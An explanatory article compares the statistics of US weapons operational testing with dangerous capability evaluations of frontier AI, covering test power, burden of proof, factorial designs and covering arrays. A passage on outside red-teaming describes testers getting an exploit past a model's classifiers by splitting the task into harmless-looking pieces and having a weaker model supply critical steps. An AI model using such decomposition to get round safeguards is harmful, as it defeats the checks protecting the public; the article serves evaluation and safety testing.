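# Defense operational test statistics and dangerous capability evaluations of frontier AI

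## What are weapons testers and AI capability evaluators each trying to find out?

In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a complete weapon or other military system under conditions close to combat, before the armed forces buy it in quantity. Dangerous capability evaluation, a newer practice, tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that causes severe harm, or help a person do it, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Weapons testers and AI evaluators both work with few, expensive trials, and both give their results to people who face a large decision, such as whether to order several hundred aircraft or release a model to the public. Their statistical problems overlap a great deal, but the tested party often hopes for a quite different result in each field, and that changes how to read the result.

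### Operational testing and DOT&E

The US military separates developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, which runs throughout the design work, engineers check parts, software and prototypes against the technical specifications and the contract. The manufacturer may run these tests itself. Operational testing comes later and, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), measures whether a system can accomplish its mission when representative personnel operate it where the military plans to use it. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing.

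*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, illustrates the difference with the Army's new XM7 rifle, which fires a larger cartridge than the older M4. Engineers can find out on a firing range whether the XM7 is as accurate as its specification requires, but they need soldiers using the new sights, ammunition and tactics together to find out whether a squad carrying 140 of the new rounds per soldier fights better than one carrying 210 of the old rounds per soldier.

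Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after years of embarrassing weapons that, according to POGO, included the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, and the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat. A Marine quoted by POGO said that counts after fights found as many as half the rifles had failed. DOT&E, whose staff the defense secretary cut by more than half in 2025, approves the plans for operational tests and reports its own assessment of the results to the secretary and to Congress. The law keeps manufacturers out of these tests and stops the Pentagon from ordering more than a small first batch, in many cases a tenth of the total, until Congress has the report. The secretary can still go ahead with a program after a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

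According to a DOT&E briefing, *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016), the purpose of operational testing is to tell troops what a system can and can't do, and to give officials facts before full production. Lillard and Freeman (2014) write in *Science of Test* that DOT&E has to judge whether the system is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, and whether the test itself was adequate.

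Testers use statistics to judge whether a test is adequate, but for a long time they had no common way to do so. Lillard and Freeman caricature the old ways of choosing a sample size: three shots because the budget allows three, eight because somebody approved eight last time, ten because ten sounds like enough, thirty because "something good happens at 30". The National Research Council had complained in 1998 that defense testing made too little use of modern statistical methods.

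In 2009 the new director, J. Michael Gilmore, instead required evaluations to include, whenever possible, a rigorous assessment of the test's confidence level, its power, and "some measure of how well the test spans the operational envelope". This envelope is the full range of conditions in which the military expects to use the system. That same year, the services' test agencies endorsed design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing test conditions deliberately. Warner (2013), then DOT&E's science advisor, writes in *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* that people still disagreed about how to apply it, and that Gilmore followed up with guidance on test plans in 2010.

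### Dangerous capability evaluations

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reserves the term "dangerous capability" for one that weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive score on a hard task does not by itself show that a model has such a capability. Whether a capability meets the definition depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a novice without centrifuges, but it might do more for a state that already has nuclear engineers and a civilian nuclear industry.

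Dangerous capability evaluations mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is a good example of how these evaluations usually work. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests at release. Anthropic has since upgraded the model, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

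The easiest evaluation to run is a set of questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for the experts who took it. Such scores are easy to compare across models, but answering questions correctly is much easier than producing a working pathogen.

In an agent task, evaluators give the model tools, a budget and a goal, and let it work on its own. One of Anthropic's biology tasks supplies a small set of RNA sequences with experimental scores for an undisclosed property. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score higher, with two hours of tool use. Anthropic ran eight attempts per model and compared the results with those of 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

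In one human trial, Anthropic had specialists try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (no better than textbooks or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. The chemists disagreed widely, with two rating the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert and a third giving it a 0. In a separate exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

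The more informative human trials include a group without the model. CSIS cites one in which people without expertise had to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of a workable result were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. In another trial it cites, 153 people did the work in a laboratory, and mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they finished the whole sequence of tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different outcomes, but they show how much the choice of task can affect the result.

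Companies compare such evidence with thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel such weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

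A company can normally still release a model that crosses a threshold, but the model needs stronger protections. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and released it on September 3, 2026, with safeguards that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it screens conversations with real-time classifiers and secures the models against theft. As MCNAIR points out in an outside review, the biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 is therefore about expert-level help, which CB-2 covers. Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2 and released it both as Claude Fable 5.1, for everyone, with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, with fewer safeguards.

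### Can it, how often, and do the safeguards hold?

An evaluation might establish whether a model can do something at all, how often it succeeds, or whether its safeguards stop it when a user asks. Each requires different evidence, but people tend to conflate them.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. In one of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and build the beginnings of an attack on it. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade, for hijacking the program's control flow, on 17 of roughly 830 targets, or about 2%. Someone interested in typical performance could fairly call that poor, but the 17 successes establish that the capability exists, regardless of the results on the other targets.

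Some capability evaluations measure how often a model succeeds. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 built working exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into an attack, in 245 of 250 trials on a version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The older Opus 5 did so in 131 of 250. Both models plainly can build these exploits, so the interesting difference is how reliably they do it. On ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs.

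The 410 runs cover only 41 flaws, because the model attempted each flaw five times in each of two modes. In one mode, the software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. An evaluator learns less about flaws in general from ten runs at one flaw than from one run at each of ten different flaws.

An average can also be the wrong statistic for finding out whether a model can do something at all. For the RNA task, Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the model's *mean* score to beat the best human participant. One of the Mythos 5.1 runs did beat the best human at prediction, but averaging it with the other runs dilutes that evidence.

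Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. Anthropic ran its cyber capability evaluations on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. If it had tested Fable 5.1 instead, the results would have described a different model, because on most interfaces Fable routes any request its classifiers flag to the older Opus 4.8. Refusals can also distort a measurement, since a model that declines a task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. For several of the biology tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse, though it still occasionally declined.

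Outside firms attacked Fable to test its safeguards. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers did get an exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. These results don't show that the underlying model lacks the skill. If someone bypassed the classifiers or stole the model, the Mythos results would be the relevant ones.

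### The vocabulary, with twenty trials

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. She varies two *factors*, which are conditions that a tester changes on purpose. One is whether the model has a debugging tool, and the other is whether the request is in English or Russian. Each factor has two possible values, called *levels*, so there are four combinations. She runs five *trials* of each combination, and all twenty fail. A trial is one independent run that can succeed or fail, and she has to state what counts as one, such as a single attempt or an afternoon of attempts with hints.

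Suppose the model's true success rate on such runs is 10%. The chance of twenty failures in a row is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the test had an 88% chance of producing at least one success. That 88% is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Power falls as the effect gets smaller. If the true success rate were 1%, the same twenty trials would have a power of only 18%.

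She can also calculate which success rates are compatible with her data. If the rate is p, the probability of twenty straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p = 13.9%. This is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest rate compatible with the data at a stated *confidence level*, here 95%. An evaluator who computed bounds this way over many evaluations would get one at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The confidence level describes this procedure and does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of having a true success rate below 13.9%.

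Lillard and Freeman use the language of hypothesis tests, in which confidence is one minus the risk of a false positive (reporting a difference where there is none). Power is one minus the risk of a false negative.

All of these figures apply to the mix of conditions that she tried. If the model can only do the job in English with the debugger, only five of her trials were relevant, and the upper bound for that combination is 45%. If a real attacker would use a tool that she left out, her twenty failures put no statistical limit on the model's success rate with that tool. Gilmore asked for coverage of the operational envelope alongside confidence and power because a long test can still miss the conditions that matter.

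### Who has to prove what

A missile might be required to hit its target more than 80% of the time. A cautious buyer assumes that the missile does not meet this requirement until the maker provides data showing otherwise. Five hits in five shots are not enough, because a missile that hits exactly 80% of the time would achieve that in about a third of such tests. Even with no misses, it takes 14 shots before the chance of such a missile hitting every time drops below 5%. A maker with a good missile should want the longer test, because the short one can't show that the missile meets the requirement.

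An AI developer usually hopes for a low score. If the evaluator assumes the model can't do the dangerous task and looks for data to overturn that assumption, five failures in five attempts don't overturn it. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all five attempts 59% of the time. Running fewer trials therefore favors the developer, as does weak elicitation, meaning poor prompts, tools or effort in drawing out the model's best performance. This can happen without anyone cheating, just because testing stopped early.

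The contrast with weapons is not absolute, because weapons makers also sometimes claim that a problem is absent. Lillard and Freeman describe power as the probability of detecting a problem if there is one, and a test too small to find problems makes a weapon look better too. POGO recounts how James Burton, an Air Force colonel, struggled for years to get the Army's approval to fire live antitank weapons at a Bradley Fighting Vehicle carrying its normal fuel and ammunition. Congress put such live fire testing under DOT&E in 1986. A claim that something works needs successes to support it, whereas a claim that a design flaw or dangerous capability is absent is easiest to make when nobody has looked very hard. In dangerous capability evaluations, the claims that reassure people are usually claims of absence.

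For those claims, the evaluator should start from the opposite assumption, that the model succeeds at some stated rate, say 10%, and require data that reject it. The twenty failures in the example are not enough, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all twenty trials 12% of the time. Twenty-nine straight failures would be enough by the usual 5% standard. The twenty trials therefore give no evidence that the model has the capability. A developer who reports only this omits the finding that matters for safety, which is that the trials also fail to show, at the 5% standard, that the model's success rate is below 10%.

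If evaluators must show that a dangerous capability is absent, a harmless model that has had little testing counts as dangerous, and the precautions restrict legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers will block some benign work. Whether such restrictions are justified depends on how bad the harm would be and how much further testing would cost. The case for them is strong when the danger is a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.

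AI companies have partly accepted the burden of showing that a dangerous capability is absent. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. OpenAI applied this burden explicitly in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

Anthropic handled CB-2 differently. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold because experts who worked with the model found weak ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that took expertise to catch. Observed weaknesses are better evidence for that conclusion than a lack of high scores. But Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version the experts used, and it calls getting the most scientific help from a model "challenging and error-prone".

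Anthropic also did not state a result that the data had to rule out. It sets numerical benchmarks for single tasks, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded several of them, but it regards the ones relevant to CB-2 as early indicators that are not sufficient on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the newer Mythos 5.2 also falls short of CB-2, but still asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Until a developer names that number, nobody can calculate how many trials are needed to show that a model is below it.

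## How do defense testers decide which conditions to test?

A test program limited to sixty flights can't test a weapon in every condition it will meet in combat, so testers have to choose. Design of experiments breaks this choice into steps. Testers decide what to measure, which conditions to vary and what sort of pattern to expect in the results. Then they pick the combinations to run, and only then work out how many runs they need. Gilmore, who had asked for coverage of the envelope in 2009, sent two memos in 2013 complaining that testers were counting runs and paying too little attention to which conditions those runs covered.

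### What to measure and what to vary

Testers call what they measure the *response*. Many military requirements are probabilities, such as hitting the target 80% of the time, but recording each shot only as a hit or a miss discards most of the information, because a miss by one meter looks the same as a miss by a hundred. DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), a June memo from Gilmore to the Navy's test agency, OPTEVFOR, told testers to look hard for a related continuous measure, such as miss distance, even when the requirement is a probability. OPTEVFOR now gives its staff the same advice. Its *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020) says a pass-or-fail response can require up to five to ten times the resources of a continuous one. An AI evaluator similarly learns more from each attempt by recording how far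 a model got through an attack, not just whether it finished.

OPTEVFOR next sorts the conditions, or factors, into those that testers deliberately vary, those they hold constant and those they only record. Only recording a condition is risky because some of its levels may never occur during the test. Gilmore gave the example of the LHA-6, an amphibious assault ship whose guns are arranged asymmetrically, so its defenses might work better against a threat from one side than from the other. Under the draft plan, testers would only record the angle from which each target arrived, although they controlled the targets remotely and could have chosen the angle.

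A list of factors taken from requirements documents can also be too short. The draft test of the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which defends ships, concentrated on single incoming targets because the requirement did, even though the Navy uses the missile against raids of two or more.

OPTEVFOR ranks factors by how much they affect performance and how often each level occurs. Testers leave rare levels out of the main design and only demonstrate them in separate runs. This rule is sensible when weather or routine determines the conditions but poor when an enemy does, because an enemy who learns that a missile fails in fog will wait for fog to act.

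### A factorial test, and half of one

Suppose testers want to know how accurate a guided rocket is. They vary the range (near or far), the altitude of the launch aircraft (low or high) and the light (day or night). A *full factorial* design tests every combination, which here takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. These results are invented and omit random variation to keep the arithmetic clear.

| Range | Altitude | Light | Miss distance | In the half test? |
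|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Low | Day | 7 m | No |
| Far | Low | Day | 7 m | Yes |
| Near | High | Day | 7 m | Yes |
| Far | High | Day | 7 m | No |
| Near | Low | Night | 9 m | Yes |
| Far | Low | Night | 17 m | No |
| Near | High | Night | 9 m | No |
| Far | High | Night | 17 m | Yes |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average result at one of its levels minus the average result at the other. Night shots miss by 13 meters on average and day shots by 7, so the main effect of darkness is 6 meters. Altitude has no main effect, and the main effect of range is 4 meters. The range figure is misleading on its own, because longer range adds 8 meters to the average miss at night and nothing by day. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors have an *interaction*.

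Each main effect compares four of the eight runs with the other four, so the testers can estimate all three effects from the same eight runs. This is why Gilmore rejected the idea that removing a factor or a level makes a test much cheaper. If the testers cancel the night flights, they also lose half their evidence about the effect of altitude.

Suppose the budget covers only four runs, and the testers choose the four marked in the table. This is a *fractional factorial* design, and each level of each factor appears twice. The two high-altitude shots miss by 7 and 17 meters and the two low-altitude shots by 7 and 9, so high altitude appears to add 4 meters to the average miss, although altitude actually has no effect. In these four runs, the high-altitude shots are near by day and far by night, while the low-altitude shots are far by day and near by night. The altitude effect is therefore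 calculated from exactly the same sum as the interaction of range and light, and no analysis of these four results can separate them. Statisticians call such effects *aliased* or *confounded*.

A design's *resolution* describes how bad this problem is. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), the July memo, defines three grades:

- **Resolution III:** testers may be unable to tell a main effect from an interaction of two other factors. The four-run rocket test has this resolution.
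- **Resolution IV:** testers can estimate every main effect separately from the two-factor interactions, but may confuse some of those interactions with each other. NIST, the US standards institute, has an example with four factors in eight runs, half of the full sixteen.
- **Resolution V:** testers can estimate all main effects and all two-factor interactions separately. Five factors in sixteen runs, half of the full 32, can achieve this.

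### Choosing a statistical model

Before the test, testers have to assume which effects are real to judge whether a small design is good enough. They express this assumption in their statistical model. A first-order model includes only main effects, while a second-order model also includes two-factor interactions and, for continuous factors such as range, curvature. DOT&E considers second-order models adequate for most operational tests because a few main effects and simple interactions dominate the behavior of most systems.

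An example in the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) shows how a model can make estimates more precise without more shots. Testers fire one missile at each of four distances, with and without smoke or some other obscurant, for eight shots in all. If the analysts assume nothing about how the conditions are related, the estimate for each condition rests on one shot and has that shot's full variance, σ². If they assume that the obscurant adds the same amount to the miss at every distance, each estimate also uses shots from other conditions, and the variance falls to 0.625σ². If they also assume that the miss grows linearly with distance, the variance falls to 0.475σ² or 0.275σ², depending on the condition. But if the assumptions are wrong, the estimates are biased and still look precise.

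Testers often have to rely on a model. Henry Dubin, technical director of the Army's operational test command, asked the Council's panel how to learn about a large number of scenarios from a smaller number of tests. The panel answered that testers can do this only by assuming that the scenarios have features in common. An AI evaluator with a few hundred trials and a practically unlimited set of possible requests has the same problem, and must also assume that what happens on one request is informative about others.

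### Placing the runs

When a full factorial is too expensive, or some combinations are impossible, testers can have software choose the runs that are best by a chosen criterion, which produces an *optimal design*. D-optimal designs make the estimated effects as precise as possible overall. I-optimal designs minimize the average uncertainty of predictions across the envelope, and G-optimal designs minimize the uncertainty at the worst point. Testers should presumably care about the worst point if a failure anywhere would be a disaster.

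These designs are optimal only if the assumed model is right. The National Research Council gives the example of a response that changes in a straight line with one factor. The best design for measuring the slope puts every run at the factor's two extremes. But testers using that design could not detect a curve, so sensible testers put some runs in the middle too.

Some conditions are also hard to change between runs. Alternating between day and night after every run would allow only two runs a day, so testers might fly three in the late afternoon and three after dark. OPTEVFOR warns that the power to detect the effect of such a hard-to-change factor will often be below 50%, although the power to detect its interactions with other factors can still be good.

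### Why power for the overall average is not enough

Each section of a Navy test plan might look careful about all this, yet the testers could still justify the number of runs with a single calculation. They would work out how many runs gave 80% power to compare the average performance across all conditions with the requirement. Gilmore wrote in the June memo that OPTEVFOR had sized nearly every design this way.

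DOT&E considers that calculation generally inappropriate for an operational test, because it depends on the number of runs and not on the conditions they cover. Sixty rocket shots at near targets in daylight would get the same power as sixty shots spread over the envelope. The average itself may also be useless. Gilmore gave the extreme example of a system that always works in one set of conditions and never in another, so that its 50% average describes its performance in neither. An average would be similarly misleading for a model that can break into a server only when it has a debugger.

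Gilmore allowed exceptions. A single test against a threshold may be right if testers can't vary any factors, or if the system absolutely must meet that threshold, as body armor must. Even then, he wanted curves showing the risk of a wrong decision at several test sizes.

Otherwise testers should calculate *factor-level power*, the power to detect a difference between the levels of a single factor. It depends on how the runs are divided among the levels. With sixty runs, a two-level factor has thirty at each level, while a five-level factor has only twelve, so a comparison between two of the five levels is much noisier. For the same reason, when the goal is to measure how performance varies, DOT&E advises against covering arrays, which software testers use to include every combination of a few factors at least once.

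Calculating statistical power for each factor also reveals poorly chosen combinations of test conditions. In tests of the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket, all the low-altitude shots were at short range and all the high-altitude shots were at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, but nobody could tell whether altitude or range was responsible. The two factors had a correlation of 1, so more shots in the same pattern would not have separated their effects.

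Partial correlation between factors also makes their effects harder to estimate. The *variance inflation factor* is the variance of an estimated effect divided by what it would be if the factors were uncorrelated. For two factors with correlation r, it equals 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.33, which is tolerable. A correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3, which makes the margin of error 2.3 times as wide, as if the testers had thrown away four fifths of their runs. DOT&E calls a value of 1 ideal and advises staying below 5. Testers can calculate it before the test begins because it depends only on the plan.

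They can also calculate how uncertain the model's predictions will be at each point in the envelope, relative to the ordinary variation between runs. A *fraction-of-design-space plot* shows how much of the envelope falls below each level of uncertainty. DOT&E uses this plot to compare two designs. In the better one, nearly 80% of the envelope has a scaled prediction variance below 4, compared with roughly 55% in the other. The plot summarizes coverage well, but it weights every part of the envelope equally, and the remaining 20% could be where the system is most dangerous. It also leaves out any factor the testers didn't list. DOT&E puts the choice of responses, factors, levels and model ahead of all these statistics.

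Flights may also depart from the test plan, so testers should check coverage again afterward. OPTEVFOR describes a test in which threat size and threat altitude each looked reasonably covered. Plotting them together showed that no medium-sized threat had flown above 100 meters, so the Navy had no data on performance under those conditions.

### Sixty runs against moving ships

DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a sample appendix for test plans, applies these ideas to a precision-guided weapon that attacks moving ships. In most runs, an aircraft carries the weapon without releasing it, and testers measure how far the seeker's aim is from the planned point. The first design has 60 such runs, at 80% confidence. A later operational test has 80 runs and more factors. The appendix reports the statistical power to detect a shift of two standard deviations ("2 sigma"), which is 10 meters if runs under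 identical conditions typically scatter by 5 meters.

| Factor | Levels | Power, 60 runs | Power, 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target maneuver | 2 | 98% | 99% (combined with jamming) |
| Target type | 4 | 80% | 68% |
| Target aspect (the side facing the weapon) | 4 | 63% | 68% |
| Sun elevation | 5 | 51.5% | 56% |

If the sun's position shifts the weapon's aim by 2 sigma, the test has a 51.5% chance of detecting the shift, so it will miss it almost half the time. At an 80% confidence level, the analysis also flags a factor with no effect 20% of the time, so the test is less informative than the 51.5% suggests. The chance of detecting an effect from target aspect is 63%, which means the test will miss it more than a third of the time. Type and aspect both have four levels in the same 60 runs, so the difference in their detection rates presumably comes from how the software arranged the runs.

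The appendix attributes the low figure for sun elevation to its five levels. The size of the model probably matters too. With every main effect and two-factor interaction included, it would have 55 coefficients to estimate from 60 runs, which leaves very little data for estimating the random variation.

DOT&E calls the 51.5% acceptable because it doesn't expect all five levels to produce different performance. This is a weak reason, since the test is supposed to find out whether they do. If engineers are confident that a rising sun and a setting sun are equivalent, they should merge those levels before the test and get more power. For the operational test, the appendix gives a better reason for accepting the low figures, which is that the earlier runs will supply additional information. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both miss a 2-sigma effect of the sun is about 21%, and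 a joint analysis of all 140 runs might do better still. But this only works if someone combines the data and the weapon hasn't changed much between the tests.

A separate design in the appendix, for targets on land, has 96 runs and more than 95% power to detect even a 1-sigma main effect. But all its coastal and urban runs take place in high humidity, and all its mountain and desert runs in low humidity. If the seeker does badly on the coast, the testers won't know whether the humidity or the background caused it. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because deserts are dry, but including a city in a dry region would have helped. The power figures don't reflect the problem because humidity is a condition that testers only record.

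### The edge of the envelope and the V-22

Testers also have to decide whether to test beyond a system's requirements. A National Research Council panel considered whether a vehicle that must carry 20 tons should be tested at 25. Testing at 25 tons gives slightly less information about performance at 20, but it shows what happens if future users need to carry more. The panel thought testing at the higher weight was more attractive for finding serious flaws than for certifying that a system meets its requirement, and it wanted operational testing to put more emphasis on finding flaws. It also advised doing more test runs under conditions where performance changes fastest. For a missile that nearly always hits at short range and nearly always misses at long range, this means more runs at the ranges in between.

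DOT&E advises against operational tests made up only of stress tests, the most demanding cases, because testers who find a problem that way may be unable to identify its cause or predict performance under other conditions. This objection matters less to an AI evaluator looking for a single success, but it matters a great deal if the model fails every stress test.

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Like any helicopter, it can enter *vortex ring state* if it descends quickly with little forward speed. The rotor then loses lift, and adding power makes the loss worse. This is a statistical interaction, because neither low forward speed nor a fast descent causes it alone. Vortex ring state is worse in a V-22 than in most helicopters because the rotors are at the wingtips, so the aircraft rolls if one loses lift before the other.

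The original plan for testing the V-22's flying qualities had 103 conditions, including tests for vortex ring state. According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from GAO, Congress's audit office, the program cut these to 49 to recover cost and schedule, and flew only 33. The 16 conditions in the reduced plan that it didn't fly were all at high gross weight, at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots, so the program skipped a whole region of the flight envelope. The same number of flown conditions, spread carefully over the envelope, might have made a respectable fractional design.

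Only some of the 103 conditions were fast descents. The tests that mattered most were at low speed, and the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, appointed by the defense secretary, counted just 10 data points that test pilots had flown below 40 knots before the accident. Seven of these were at descent rates above 800 feet per minute, and the most extreme were 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots and 1,600 at 40 knots. The pilots were checking a flight manual warning against descending faster than 800 feet per minute below 40 knots. The operational test team said it could work within that limit, and the Navy's aviation command chose not to explore further.

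In April 2000, during a night operational test at Marana, Arizona, a V-22 was following another aircraft in to land, flying at about 40 knots and descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. It rolled and hit the ground upside down, killing 19 Marines.

Missing tests were one cause among several. The pilots had gone well beyond the limit in the manual's warning, and investigators also blamed poor coordination by the lead crew. The manual had misplaced the warning in a passage about a different problem. Test pilots had flown at twice the permitted descent rate, but that was not fast enough to reach the point where the aircraft's behavior changed, so nobody had seen the violent roll or learned how little warning a pilot would get. A 1995 safety analysis had rated loss of lift as potentially catastrophic but unlikely, without mentioning a roll, and had prescribed training as the remedy.

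After the crash, test pilots flew to find the boundary of vortex ring state. By the time the panel reported, they had flown 57 data events and entered vortex ring state seven times, always below 40 knots and at descent rates of 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute. DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey*, an assessment of the program after flying resumed in 2002, reports that further tests found the boundary close to where engineers had predicted early in development. The panel had thought that a pilot's steering could set off the roll, but in these tests control inputs inside the boundary delayed it. The program has since added a cockpit warning for both pilots.

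## Can a language model's input space be covered in the same way?

Engineers could name and measure the axes of the V-22's flight envelope, such as forward speed, descent rate and weight, but a request to a language model is text of almost any length and has no such axes. The outcome may also depend on who is typing, which tools the model has and how long it is allowed to work. Evaluators have to define their own factors and levels for all of this before they can assess coverage.

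### Factors for a dangerous capability evaluation

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) gives defense testers a starting list of factors, grouped by user, task, document, system and answer. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, mostly has in mind systems that answer questions from a fixed set of documents. She warns that even a simple system has more factors than anyone can test.

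Several of her factors matter for dangerous capabilities. One is the user's expertise, which she divides into novice, mid-career and advanced. She also has testers compare people's performance with and without the model, as the better trials of biological help do. Her factor for errors in the prompt, such as a false assumption, may matter more than it seems, because models tend to agree with their users. A novice with a wrong idea about growing a virus may come away still believing it, so a test in which experts write all the prompts could overstate how much the model helps novices. Evaluators can usually hold constant most of her document factors, such as footnotes and scan quality.

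O'Brien wrote for testers whose users want the system to work. The attacker appears in her tables only as one level of one factor, an intentional request for forbidden information. She has no factors for language, tools, the amount of text the model may produce, or whether safeguards are on. She does repeat identical prompts, but to check that the answers are consistent, whereas an attacker repeats a prompt to get another chance. An invented list for a cyber evaluation might look like this:

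| Factor | Four levels | In O'Brien's tables? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a flaw; exploit it; spread through a network; all three | Left to the tester |
| User skill | No human help; novice; mid-career; expert | Mostly |
| Language | English; Russian; Mandarin; Swahili | No |
| Prompt style | Plain; technical jargon; role-play; split into small steps | Partly |
| Tools | None; web search; code execution; code execution and a debugger | No |
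| Token budget | 100,000; 1 million; 10 million; 100 million | No |
| Attempts | 1; 5; 25; 100 | Only to check consistency |
| Safeguards | None; refusal training; classifiers; both | No |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The number of attempts is an awkward factor because it changes what counts as a trial. At its highest level, one trial is a batch of 100 attempts, and the trial succeeds if any attempt succeeds.

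*ASTRAL* (2025), a method for generating safety tests for language models, has a shorter list of factors: the category of harm, the writing style (such as slang, role-play or misspellings) and the persuasion technique. It tests whether a model behaves safely when someone asks for something harmful, so factors that affect what the model can do, such as tools and token budget, matter less. It proposes a technique from software testing for choosing a manageable subset of the combinations.

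### Covering arrays

Eight factors with four levels each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, far too many to run if a single trial can take hours. A *covering array* of *strength* t is a much shorter list of runs in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. A strength-2, or pairwise, array must include runs that combine Russian with the debugger, Russian with role-play, and role-play with the debugger, but it need not include a run with all three.

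There are 28 ways to choose two factors out of eight, and any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so the array has to cover 28 × 16 = 448 pairs. Each run sets all eight factors, so it covers 28 pairs. For strength 3, there are 56 ways to choose three factors, each with 64 combinations of levels, so the array has to cover 3,584 triples. Each run covers 56 of them.

If no pair appeared twice, 16 runs would cover all 448 pairs. Some repetition is unavoidable, but 28 runs are enough. Each factor's levels can be numbered from 1 to 4. Sixteen runs can cover every pair for the first four factors. In these runs, the other four factors copy the first four, so that the fifth always has the same level number as the first, the sixth the same as the second, and so on. This leaves only the pairs in which a factor and its copy have different levels. Twelve more runs cover these, each with the first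 four factors all at one level and their copies all at another. It might be possible to save a few runs, but not many. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) reports that even seven such factors need 21 runs.

For triples, NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives an array of 151 runs for ten factors with four levels each. Deleting two factors leaves a valid array for eight, so 151 runs, about 0.2% of the full 65,536, are enough here. When NIST chose runs at random, it needed more than 900 to cover every triple of the same ten factors.

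The size of an array grows roughly as vᵗ log n, where v is the number of levels per factor, t the strength and n the number of factors. Adding levels or raising the strength therefore increases the number of runs much more than adding factors does. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,007 runs for eight factors with six levels each at strength 4. NIST has also produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors, and it advises keeping the number of levels per factor below about ten. An evaluator who is unsure whether a condition matters should therefore usually include it, with only two or three levels.

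Some combinations are impossible, such as a model with no tools spreading through a network. The evaluator has to specify these before the software builds the array, so that it can avoid them. Deleting the impossible runs afterward could also remove the only appearance of some other pair, such as Swahili with the largest token budget.

### How many factors does a failure involve?

The case for testing only combinations of two or three settings comes from ordinary software. A program might crash only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, and a pairwise array with suitable levels will always find that bug. In 1999, NIST began studying how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. In a NASA database system, 67% of failures depended on just one setting, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three.

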